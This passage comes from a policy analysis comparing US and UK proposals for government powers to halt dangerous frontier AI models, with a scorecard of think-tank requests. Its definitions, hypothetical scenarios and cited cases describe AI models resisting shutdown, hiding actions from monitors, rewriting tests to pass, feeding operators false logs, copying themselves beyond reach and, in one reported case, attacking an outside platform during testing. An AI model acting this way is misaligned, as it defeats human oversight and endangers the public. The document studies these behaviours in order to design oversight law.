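3. The company preserves the model's weights and activity records, warns users and confirms that it has complied. CISA checks this by audit, inspection or other means.
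4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

The bill sets no time limit on an order. A company that disobeyed one could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

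Any of four events counts as a covered incident:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a model
- behaviour its developer or operator didn't intend that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- a model hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

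Only the second requires harm, so officials could act on a near miss, which SB 53 mostly doesn't cover. But the fourth has no minimum severity, so it might cover a coding assistant that rewrote a test to make its own faulty program pass. The Secretary would have to respond proportionately, and shutting down a model used by millions of people over one rewritten test would be hard to defend in court. The company would still have to obey until a court decided otherwise.

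The bill covers models whose training would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. It applies to companies that offer such technology to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. The Secretary would have to update these definitions every year. The bill may not cover a model that a company keeps for itself, since a developer could argue that an unreleased model earns nothing and isn't available to anyone else.

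The bill's exception for testing is a more surprising gap. Lieu and Moran said that the July attack on Hugging Face showed why the bill was needed, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). But OpenAI's models carried out that attack during an internal evaluation, and the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment. Congress could settle the question with one sentence, which would be better than arguing about it during an attack.

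The attack can't have inspired the original draft, because the text on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public.

The bill would let officials act quickly once they knew of a covered incident, but a company would have 15 days to report one, the same as in California. Unless someone told the Secretary sooner, the model could run for two weeks before anyone considered an order.

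### Three bills for the Commerce Department

Three other proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in whether a company needs permission in advance.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) notes that the largest developers would have had to hire licensed outside organisations to check their safety work. The bill's test was whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This test suits a regulator with months to decide, but officials would struggle to apply it in an afternoon.

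The original bill would have required developers to report a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, but would have let officials intervene only in large events, according to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add language on containing models, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte isn't formally a sponsor of the new version. The new version would let the government block dangerous models but has no binding federal safety standards.

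Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get officials' approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Unlike under an emergency bill, the government wouldn't have to prove that something had gone wrong to block a release. This is a strong check on release, but it does less about a model that becomes dangerous while its developer is still using it privately. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory pre-release testing by the Energy Department in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

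The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the act on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), and a discussion draft followed.

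The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, limit the inputs used to develop them and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues pointed out that CAISI could use these powers to effectively ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft would take 18 months to come into force, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. This timing makes sense if officials already have enough information to use the orders well, but during those 18 months they would have to get most of that information through voluntary arrangements.

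### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would make a halt much harder to obtain. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a halt would require an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. These figures closely follow SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, but SB 53 uses them to help decide which risks a company must assess and report, while Anthropic would use them to decide when a model could be stopped.

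Under the Anthropic bill described by Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent threat. To block the model, Commerce would then have to petition a federal judge in Washington. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

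Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model running. The judge would hear about that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove a catastrophic threat to win. The delay seems a bigger problem, because evaluators could take three days to send a warning and Commerce would then need to write its own detailed case. In Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the government has to halt a model within 48 hours.

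The warning might never come, because evaluators could certify themselves and developers would pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. An evaluator who sent a developer to court would probably get little work afterward.

Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved, because it was cut off from its models' customers for 19 days in June and July. Its draft would bar any other federal department or official from suspending a model's development, release or internal use. The draft was also meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought it might make a halt harder than it is now. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the language on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

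### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Who decides | Trigger | What could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security Secretary | Any of four kinds of incident | One user's access, up to the whole model |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | A dangerous model; in the July version, a large event | Release or use |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | A company wants to release an advanced model | Release, until approved |
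| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Secretary | Unacceptable danger, or an emergency | Release; other activity under emergency orders |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent threat to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage | Release or use |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress, in advance | None; the ban applies from the start | Superintelligence permanently; advanced AI development temporarily |

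The first and fifth rows differ most on court review. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government stops the model and the company goes to court afterwards, whereas Anthropic would make the government go to court first. The order may matter more than the threshold, because even a low threshold is little use if a hearing takes longer than the emergency.

A September bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Congress would impose the ban now, which avoids the question of when officials should act and leaves them less room to favour one company. But someone would still have to decide when a system became superintelligent, and a ban on future systems would not help if an existing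 model attacked a power grid.

California might also create its own power to halt a model. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered work on an AI kill switch, and his recommendations followed on 18 November. The recommendations can't bind companies, so the legislature would have to pass a law. Anthropic's draft would probably block such a law if the law covered catastrophic risks. The latest versions of the three Commerce bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

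None of the federal proposals was close to passing in early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached the floor. Any bills that haven't passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire.

### Which ideas go back to think tanks

The clearest precedent is the Gladstone plan of February 2024, which proposed both licensing and emergency powers. The MONITOR Act matches at least two of the four elements of licensing, item 15 on the scored list: a rule-making agency and a requirement for permission to deploy. The SAFE draft also includes an agency, and its limits on the inputs to development could include the ceiling on training compute that the Gladstone plan proposed.

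Item 16, emergency powers, scores lower. The AI Kill Switch Act matches one of its four elements, orders to halt a model's capabilities or take precautions. The Act creates no licences that could be suspended, no power to impose a general moratorium and no right for companies to sue for their losses. The temporary pause in the Sanders-Casar bill is a kind of moratorium, but Congress would impose it directly. Both items are classed as "proposed" for legal force, and neither has a course to score.

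The SAFE draft's evaluators resemble the resident inspectors that Wasil and colleagues called for in July 2024, but the evaluators would test models against government standards as well as observe. This is the closest match between a bill on halting AI models and a think tank's institutional design, although the bill and the proposal could both have borrowed the idea from nuclear regulation.

There's little evidence that the bills took their text from any of these reports. The AI Kill Switch Act cites none of them. SB 53 is a nearer source for Anthropic's threshold, and the duty to maintain a shutdown capability appeared in California's SB 1047 in February 2024, the same month as the Gladstone plan. Advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI publicly supported Lieu's bill at its launch, but that doesn't show who wrote it.

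Those same two groups and others signed a letter to Senate leaders in September, published by ARI (2026), setting out the minimum they would accept from a federal law. They wanted binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluations and protection for state laws. They did not list a power to halt a model in an emergency. Binding standards would need enforcement, but that could be a fine months later.

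The AI Kill Switch Act counts as sweeping by the four tests for telling narrow measures from sweeping ones. Its text defines the class of companies it covers, but those companies must obey orders, the broadest triggers depend on an official's judgement, and an order can last indefinitely. Anthropic's draft is narrower because it sets a numerical threshold, although a judge would still have to predict how many people a model was about to hurt.

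### One emergency under three triggers

Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from a frontier model it has released, and supplies the model to a company that schedules medicine deliveries to hospitals. On Monday 1 February 2027, staff notice odd orders and tell the model to stop. It ignores them and hides its activity from their monitoring software, but nobody is hurt.

By Thursday, deliveries to 30 hospitals have stopped. Two patients have died, and doctors expect about 40 more deaths or severe injuries if supplies don't resume. The following Monday, the model disrupts a second distributor, and the doctors raise their estimate to 200.

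| Date | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | Homeland Security can issue an order | The developer must report a loss of control; officials probably can't intervene | No power to halt the model |
| Thursday 4 February | Homeland Security can issue an order | Depends on whether this counts as a large event | Still no power, because the threat is to fewer than 50 people |
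| Monday 8 February | Homeland Security can issue an order | Officials can probably intervene | Commerce can ask a judge for an order |

The first column assumes that Homeland Security knows about the problem. But the 15-day reporting deadline might not fall until 16 February or later, so the department could have the power to act from the first day and lose it before hearing about the incident. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, officials might receive a report but have no power to act on it.

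Intervening would cause the least disruption on the first Monday, when the developer might only have to cut off one customer. A week later, the second distributor would also need help to keep working without the model. On Thursday, the outcome under Anthropic's draft would depend on whether the doctors forecast 40 victims or 60, a difference they could not reliably predict.

### The case for and against a halting power

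Supporters of a halting power argue that a company can't always be trusted to stop its own model. It might keep the model running because it fears losing money or being sued, or because it believes its engineers are about to fix the problem. A frontier model could endanger people who have never used it and have no say in the decision. Supporters also point out that the government already grounds aircraft it considers unsafe.

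*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that all these proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The first complaint is a little unfair to the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the Secretary and lists the people to consult. The complaint about when a shutdown would be justified is much stronger. If "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer" is enough for a covered incident, the Secretary could find one at almost any large AI company on almost any day.

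Clearer wording would help, but officials would still have to use judgement. A threshold of 10 deaths is easy to apply because the harm has already happened by the time it is met. To allow earlier action, a law has to describe suspicious behaviour, and researchers still disagree about when such behaviour is dangerous. One compromise would be to allow only small interventions on weak evidence, such as suspending one customer's access for 48 hours, and require more evidence for a wider or longer halt. The AI Kill Switch Act goes partway by requiring proportionate action, but it leaves the steps to the Secretary.

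#### Political abuse

An administration could use a halting power to punish a company that criticised it or to help a competitor. Hashim described Anthropic as the target of "a capricious executive branch" and thought the company had drafted its proposal to protect itself. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a report to Congress after each order, but it sets no deadline for the appeals court, so a company that won after three months could already have lost its customers.

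The executive branch took Anthropic's models offline without an express power to do so, and opponents of creating one have to account for that. A statute could improve on this by stating the grounds for a halt, naming one person who is responsible, and making the order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. A determined president could still use export controls instead, unless Congress also prevented that. Anthropic's draft tries to do so, but it would make officials wait for a court even in an emergency.

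#### Damage to people who rely on the model

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide from CSET, explains that officials can intervene at many levels to stop an AI model, from one internet address or chip to an entire data centre. Broader interventions tend to cause more disruption, and a hospital or an airline might depend on the model that officials want to stop. The guide advises officials to look for the least disruptive intervention that will work and to know in advance who controls it.

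Despite its name, the AI Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider gradual measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. This answers part of the objection to halting a model, but an untested backup may still fail, and customers often don't know which model their suppliers use.

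Trump's June memorandum requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, while Lieu's bill would let Homeland Security order a company to disable such a system. The Homeland Security Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Defense Secretary. Congress should decide which takes precedence before a company receives conflicting orders from the military and CISA.

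A mandatory off switch could also become a target, because a foreign government that gained control of it could disable the model whenever it chose. Developers could reduce the risk by requiring several people to approve a shutdown, but each extra approval takes time. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the bill and describe a rogue AI that has already changed the passwords on its own servers. A switch would stop such an AI only if the AI couldn't reach it.

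#### Copies that nobody can recall

An order to a developer can't halt a model that is running elsewhere. Rep. Ted Lieu acknowledged in remarks posted by his office that his bill, as written, wouldn't cover open-weight models, which he called "a difficult problem".

Closed models can also escape their developer's control. Colgan and colleagues describe an agent that a mid-sized firm builds from a licensed frontier model and runs in a rented part of a data centre. The agent breaks into several hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also feeds the firm false logs. The frontier model's developer controls neither the agent nor the machines it runs on.

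The AI Kill Switch Act would be hard to apply in this case. The mid-sized firm would probably earn too little to be covered by the bill, which requires $500 million. The developer would be large enough to receive an order but unable to carry it out. The Secretary could widen the definition by rule to include smaller firms. That still wouldn't cover the data centre's operator, which controls the machines but doesn't offer the model to anyone.

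Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites where it could run are smaller, more numerous and harder to find. If an agent can copy itself faster than officials can find it and issue orders, cutting off one site at a time won't work.

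This is a good argument against relying on a halting power, but it hardly justifies going without one. Many dangerous models will run on machines that their developers control, at least at first, so an early order might stop them from spreading. A threshold as high as Anthropic's is therefore risky. It protects companies from needless shutdowns by making officials wait until a catastrophe is imminent, but by then the model may already have copies beyond the reach of American courts.

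## UK power to intervene in an AI emergency

Parliament has never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model. Ministers could stretch a general emergency law from 2004 to cover some cases, and a cyber security bill still before Parliament would let them give orders to many organisations that use AI. In 2024, Labour promised a separate law for the companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers have not yet introduced it.

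### What CLTR asked for

CLTR published *Preparing for AI security incidents* in September 2025, to coincide with the Labour Party's annual conference. Its author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, also wrote CLTR's 2024 proposal on incident reporting. The report's main finding, as the law firm Burges Salmon quotes it in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, was that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis". The government relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies, which the report called "imperfect and fragile".

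According to TIME's *In the Loop*, Shaffer Shane expected ministers to pull levers in an emergency that might need action within hours, and only then find them "not really attached to anything".

The report contains 34 proposals for the promised AI bill, under four objectives modelled on Britain's approach to biological security:

- **Anticipation:** the government gets information about threats from frontier AI, so that it can assess risks and plan for particular scenarios.
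- **Prevention:** government and companies manage the threats they already know about.
- **Preparation:** officials regularly test the country's response, with leading AI companies taking part.
- **Response:** ministers have strong legal powers to make AI companies act quickly during an incident.

CLTR also wanted a published national strategy for AI security.

The plan differs from the EU's AI Act, which regulates individual models, but only in part. It would also regulate a model in a crisis by letting a minister restrict access to it, at the time when this would cost the developer most. Shaffer Shane told TIME that emergency preparedness means accepting "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than one would like, and preparing for the consequences. That makes the plan more acceptable to a government that wants American investment.

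Four of the requests would put legal duties on companies. The four questions that separate narrow measures from sweeping ones give these results:

| Request | Whom it covers | What they must do | Trigger | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Supply information in an emergency | Sweeping | Narrow | Sweeping | Narrow | Mixed |
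| Follow ministers' directions | Sweeping | Sweeping | Sweeping | Sweeping | Sweeping |
| Restrict access to a model | Sweeping | Sweeping | Sweeping | Sweeping | Sweeping |

The first row is based on a bill that would define which companies must report and what counts as a serious incident, as the three American state laws do. The other rows are based on ministers deciding when an emergency had begun and which companies to involve. Parliament could change the last two powers from sweeping to mixed by defining in the Act which companies they cover and making every order expire after, say, a week.

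### What the Civil Contingencies Act allows

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 doesn't mention AI, but it defines an emergency mostly by its effects. An event qualifies if it threatens serious damage to human welfare in the UK, including loss of life and disruption to health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water or energy. If an AI model stopped hospitals or bank payments from working, that could qualify, whether or not a person had instructed the model to do it.

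Ministers would use the Act like this:

1. They satisfy themselves that an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen, that they urgently need new powers to deal with it, and that existing law might be too slow or too weak.
2. The King makes emergency regulations on their advice. If that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone.
3. The regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including banning specified activities and requisitioning property. They must be proportionate and respect human rights law.
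4. Ministers put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

On paper, then, ministers could order a British data centre to switch off a model, or a developer's London office to hand over its records. CLTR's claim that they lack the necessary powers is too strong for an emergency of that severity, though it is much more convincing for the stage before an emergency becomes that severe.

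If a developer found that its model had been hiding its actions from the company's monitoring software, but the model had caused no damage or injury, a minister would struggle to show that serious damage was about to happen. A court could quash regulations made without good grounds. The minister could satisfy the Act by waiting until the damage was obvious, but an order would do the most good before then.

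The Act also doesn't require data centres to prepare to carry out an order, whether by installing a means of shutting down one customer's model, keeping a secure line to the government or practising their response. The penalties would do little to deter a large company, because emergency regulations can't create an offence punishable by more than three months in prison.

Nobody knows how well the powers would work. During COVID-19, ministers relied on public health law and a new Act instead. In July 2026, the security minister, Angela Eagle, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee that she didn't think any government had ever used the emergency powers in their current form (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

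At the same hearing, Roger Hargreaves, who runs the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in the Cabinet Office, said a business can make a decision that is rational for itself but leads to an emergency for everyone else. He described the government's powers to step in as "very general" and said officials are examining whether they need better ones. Hargreaves was talking about businesses in general, but his description fits an AI developer that keeps a risky model running because a pause would help its competitors. The government plans to publish its review of the Act in 2027.

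### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that the bill was still in the Commons in May 2026, when ministers carried it over into a new session. It had reached the Lords by July. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office was still promising to pass it and to table another amendment, so it was not law in early December.

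The bill mainly covers organisations that could be victims of cyber attacks. It sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, power and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. Developing a frontier model doesn't bring a company under these rules, but a developer might be covered if, for example, it runs a large data centre in Britain or a regulator designates it as a critical supplier to a hospital.

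#### Orders to the organisations that use AI

Part 4 of the bill would let the Secretary of State give directions to regulated organisations to protect national security. In the Lords, Baroness Lloyd of Effra proposed government amendments that would let ministers use regulations to extend this power to others that carry on essential activities or provide essential goods or services (UK Parliament, *Third Marshalled List of Amendments*, 2026).

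They would also create "vendor-related directions". If a supplier's product created a risk to national security, a minister could order an organisation to stop using it, remove it or disable it, even if the supplier was based abroad. For example, if an American model that schedules operations for a group of hospitals began to behave dangerously, a minister could order the hospitals to disconnect it without having authority over its developer.

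Both Houses would normally have to approve the regulations that specify who can receive these directions. In an urgent case, ministers could make the regulations first and get approval within 28 days. They would have to consult the supplier and the customer before giving a direction, unless that was impractical or would harm national security.

Of the British government's own proposals, this is the closest to an AI intervention power, and it is sweeping when judged by the four questions. Ministers choose who receives an order, decide whether national security is at risk, control what the recipients use and can leave the order in force indefinitely. There is little sign that CLTR inspired it. It closely resembles the law that ministers used to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from British telephone networks. The power also leaves the model running, and people at home and businesses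 outside the essential sectors could keep using the model.

#### The kill switch amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, tried to amend the bill to create a power over the AI models themselves. On 2 June 2026, Sobel told the Commons that Britain was "helpless to act in an AI emergency" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). More than ten MPs, including two Conservatives, supported the amendment.

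It would have allowed regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) gives the full text. A minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that:

- someone or something had compromised an important network or information system
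- an AI system had caused or contributed to this
- the result was a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have reported to Parliament within seven days, and companies could have asked the High Court to cancel an order or award compensation. The most useful provisions would have made data centres prepare by installing the equipment needed to carry out an order, keeping secure communication channels and holding regular exercises. The existing emergency law does not require any of these preparations.

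The wording was narrower than the power Sobel described to MPs. Sobel said the power could be used on sufficient evidence that things would go wrong, and to deal with superintelligent AI being developed in British data centres. But under the text, it could be used only once a network had already been compromised, and only for AI systems available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain. It would not have covered a developer training a dangerous model in private.

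The amendment was listed for debate on 16 June, but the bill went to the Lords without it. Even if MPs had accepted it, ministers would have had no new power until they wrote the regulations. The amendment also came from a source other than CLTR's report. The campaign group ControlAI says in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal.

In September, Sobel introduced a separate bill that ControlAI had drafted, according to UnHerd (2026). ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time.

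Other amendments would have required less. In February, the Conservative technology spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether an AI system had failed in a way not seen before in that sector, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). This would cover the near misses that California's law mostly leaves out. Another amendment in the June debate would have sent technical details of AI-related incidents to AISI within 72 hours. In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones proposed a clause on standards, inspection and enforcement powers for AISI, which now tests models only with companies' consent. The government's 30 November summary of the bill mentioned no AI-specific duty.

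### The AI bill that ministers keep postponing

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that July repeated the aim but didn't announce a bill. By November, Peter Kyle wanted a bill that would make companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and give AISI more independence from ministers.

Neither goal involved an emergency power. A law that made testing compulsory could still have left a minister unable to act on a bad result. Supporters of legislation also worried about enforcement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* pointed to geopolitics and to how much more developers know about their models than governments do.

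The bill was then repeatedly delayed. In 2025, after Trump returned to office, Kyle decided to prepare a broader bill that also covered copyright, which delayed it until at least 2026. When CLTR published its report that September, Burges Salmon noted that the government still hadn't announced the bill's scope or a consultation date. The delay also affected item 1 on the scored list, the 2023 request that developers tell the British government about their models, since the bill was the obvious place to require this.

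A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026. Burnham has since indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

#### The Manchester Compact

Burnham was already planning to use Britain's G20 presidency to broker a global agreement in September, presenting the country as an honest broker (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he named the agreement the Manchester Compact and set out four "guardrails":

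1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

The first is closest to a power to intervene, but it leaves open who would step in and whether a company would have to obey. AISI is due to publish details of new standards for countries to discuss before the G20 meets in Miami. G20 agreements aren't normally legally binding, so each country would still have to write its own law.

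#### Whether principles should come first

Burnham argues that nations must act together to keep AI under human control, which is a reasonable argument for international rules on how companies train and release models. If Britain alone restricted training, a company could train its models elsewhere, and British officials might lose access to the models they most want to test. Britain also has a diplomatic reason for caution because, as TIME noted, Washington increasingly saw rules like the EU's as hostile to American economic interests.

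There is less reason to wait for an international agreement before creating an emergency power, which would cost companies little until a minister used it. Parliament could legislate now and amend the law later to fit an agreement. Britain already gives ministers powers over floods and epidemics without waiting for a treaty.

Hargreaves gave the Lords committee a different reason for not rewriting emergency law: the existing frameworks are general, which "allows us to do a lot within them". Shaffer Shane would reply that general powers might fail when officials have only hours to act. Both could be right, because officials could lawfully use a broad power on a data centre but would be slow to do so if nobody had prepared.

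The timetable is the biggest problem. According to *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (Barker, 2026), Burnham will host the summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has already spent more than a year in Parliament. If ministers introduced an AI bill straight after the summit and it took as long, it wouldn't become law before December 2028. Ministers might then need months more to write the regulations, and the next general election is due by August 2029.

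Parliament could legislate much faster after a disaster, as it did with the Coronavirus Act, but a law passed during an emergency can't require data centres to practise beforehand. Burnham has reason to hurry, because his advisers at AISI told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times. Barker thinks his timeline could still change dramatically. On 2 December, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyber attacks.

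### What an order could do about a developer abroad

Most frontier developers are American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is in California. Even if ministers had every power CLTR asked for, their ability to intervene would depend heavily on where the model was running.

| Where the model runs | Who could carry out a British order | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
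| In a British data centre | The data centre's operator | Copies in other countries |
| Abroad, serving British customers | The developer, its customers and internet providers | Service to other countries; some users who disguise their location |
| On British users' own machines | Each user, if officials can find them | Copies that officials haven't found |
| Abroad, attacking British systems | The victims, by disconnecting or blocking traffic | The model itself, and attacks on other countries |

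An order would work best in the second case. Companies can check a user's location more easily than their nationality, which Anthropic was unable to check in June 2026, and technology companies already withhold products from particular countries. A developer with British staff and customers would probably obey an order to cut off users in Britain, if only to avoid losing the British market permanently.

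If the company refused, ministers could order internet providers to block its service, provided Parliament had given them that power. British courts already order such blocks against piracy sites. A block would be imprecise, because many people use a model through another company's product and may not know which model it is. The block would also harm mainly the British organisations that relied on the service.

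British ministers can do least when the model is running in the US. If a model in Virginia or Texas were attacking British hospitals, ministers could help the hospitals defend themselves, but someone in the US would have to stop the model. Ministers would need the developer's cooperation or an order from an American official, and it is uncertain whether American officials have the legal power to give one.

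Personal contact might achieve more than a British statute in the first few hours of an emergency. On the weekend before his announcement, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about what they were seeing in their research. Both would probably take the prime minister's call in an emergency too, though they might still disagree with him about whether to turn off the model.

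A legal power would matter more then, even if it covered only the company's business in Britain. A minister could back up a request by ordering the company to stop serving Britain and fining it if it ignored the order. That would give Britain some influence over a decision made in California, though much less than the American government has.

### How the requested powers score

| Requested power | Closest British measure since the report | Legal force | Match |
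|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report serious AI incidents | None for AI developers; the cyber bill's 24-hour duty falls on the organisations it regulates | Absent | 0 of 1 |
| Ministers demand information from AI companies | None aimed at AI companies | Absent | 0 of 1 |
| Ministers direct AI companies' actions | The cyber bill's national security directions, if the company is one they can reach | Proposed | 0 or 1 of 1 |
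| Ministers restrict public access to a model | None; vendor-related directions would cover only specified organisations | Absent | 0 of 1 |

None of these powers has a course to score. Item 17 on the scored list combines the second and fourth, so its legal force is rated absent and its match 0 of 2. It counts as sweeping because the power to restrict access is the larger part of the request.

A generous scorer could count vendor-related directions as a partial restriction on access, which would make item 17 "proposed" with a match of 1 of 2. Sobel's amendment would also have matched one element, but it isn't in the bill. The Civil Contingencies Act doesn't count as adoption because Parliament passed it 21 years before CLTR's report. But ministers might be able to use it for both elements of item 17 in a severe enough emergency, at least within Britain, so a score of zero may understate their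 power.

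## Why some measures were adopted and others were not

By early December 2026, only three of the seventeen scored requests had led to binding measures that were still in place: reporting of dangerous events, protection for insiders and, in small part, an AI emergency unit. American lawmakers adopted narrow requests more often than sweeping ones, though the numbers are very small. The British government adopted neither kind.

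### The full scorecard

The table gives each request's legal force, course (if any) and match. Requests marked "internal" concern how a government organises itself, so the test for narrow and sweeping measures doesn't apply to them.

| Request | Addressed to | Scope | US | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Information about models | UK | Narrow | Binding; revoked; 1 or 2 of 4 | Absent; 0 of 4 |
| 2. Reports of dangers | Any | Narrow | Binding in three states; kept in two, weakened in New York; 2 of 2 | Absent; 0 of 2 |
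| 3. Learning from incidents | UK | Internal | Binding in three states; kept in two, weakened in New York; up to 3 of 3 | Absent; 0 of 3 |
| 4. Channels for insiders | US | Narrow | Binding in two states; kept; 2 of 3 | Absent; 0 of 3 |
| 5. Interviews with staff | US | Narrow | Absent; 0 of 4 | Absent; 0 of 4 |
| 6. Resident inspectors | US | Mixed | Proposed; at least 1 of 3 | Absent; 0 of 3 |
| 7. Checks on frontier models | UK | Mixed | Voluntary; kept; 2 of 3 | Voluntary; kept; 2 of 3 |
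| 8. A standing watch on AI | US | Internal | Voluntary; kept; 1 of 2 | Voluntary; kept; 1 of 2 |
| 9. A test for loss of control | Any | Internal | Absent; 0 of 2 | Absent; 0 of 2 |
| 10. AI emergency unit | US | Internal | Binding; kept; 1 of 3 | Voluntary; kept; 1 of 3 |
| 11. Response plans | US | Internal | Voluntary; unclear; at most 1 of 3 | Unclear for AI |
| 12. Emergency drills | US | Internal | Voluntary; unclear; 1 of 2 | Unclear for AI |
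| 13. Division of responsibility | US | Internal | Binding; revoked; 0 or 1 of 1 | Unclear for AI |
| 14. Links with other countries | US | Internal | Voluntary; unclear; at least 1 of 3 | Proposed; at most 1 of 3 |
| 15. Licensing | US | Sweeping | Proposed; at least 2 of 4 | Absent; 0 of 4 |
| 16. Emergency powers (Gladstone) | US | Sweeping | Proposed; 1 of 4 | Proposed in part; 0 or 1 of 4 |
| 17. Emergency powers (CLTR) | UK | Sweeping | Proposed; at least 1 of 2 | Absent; 0 of 2 |

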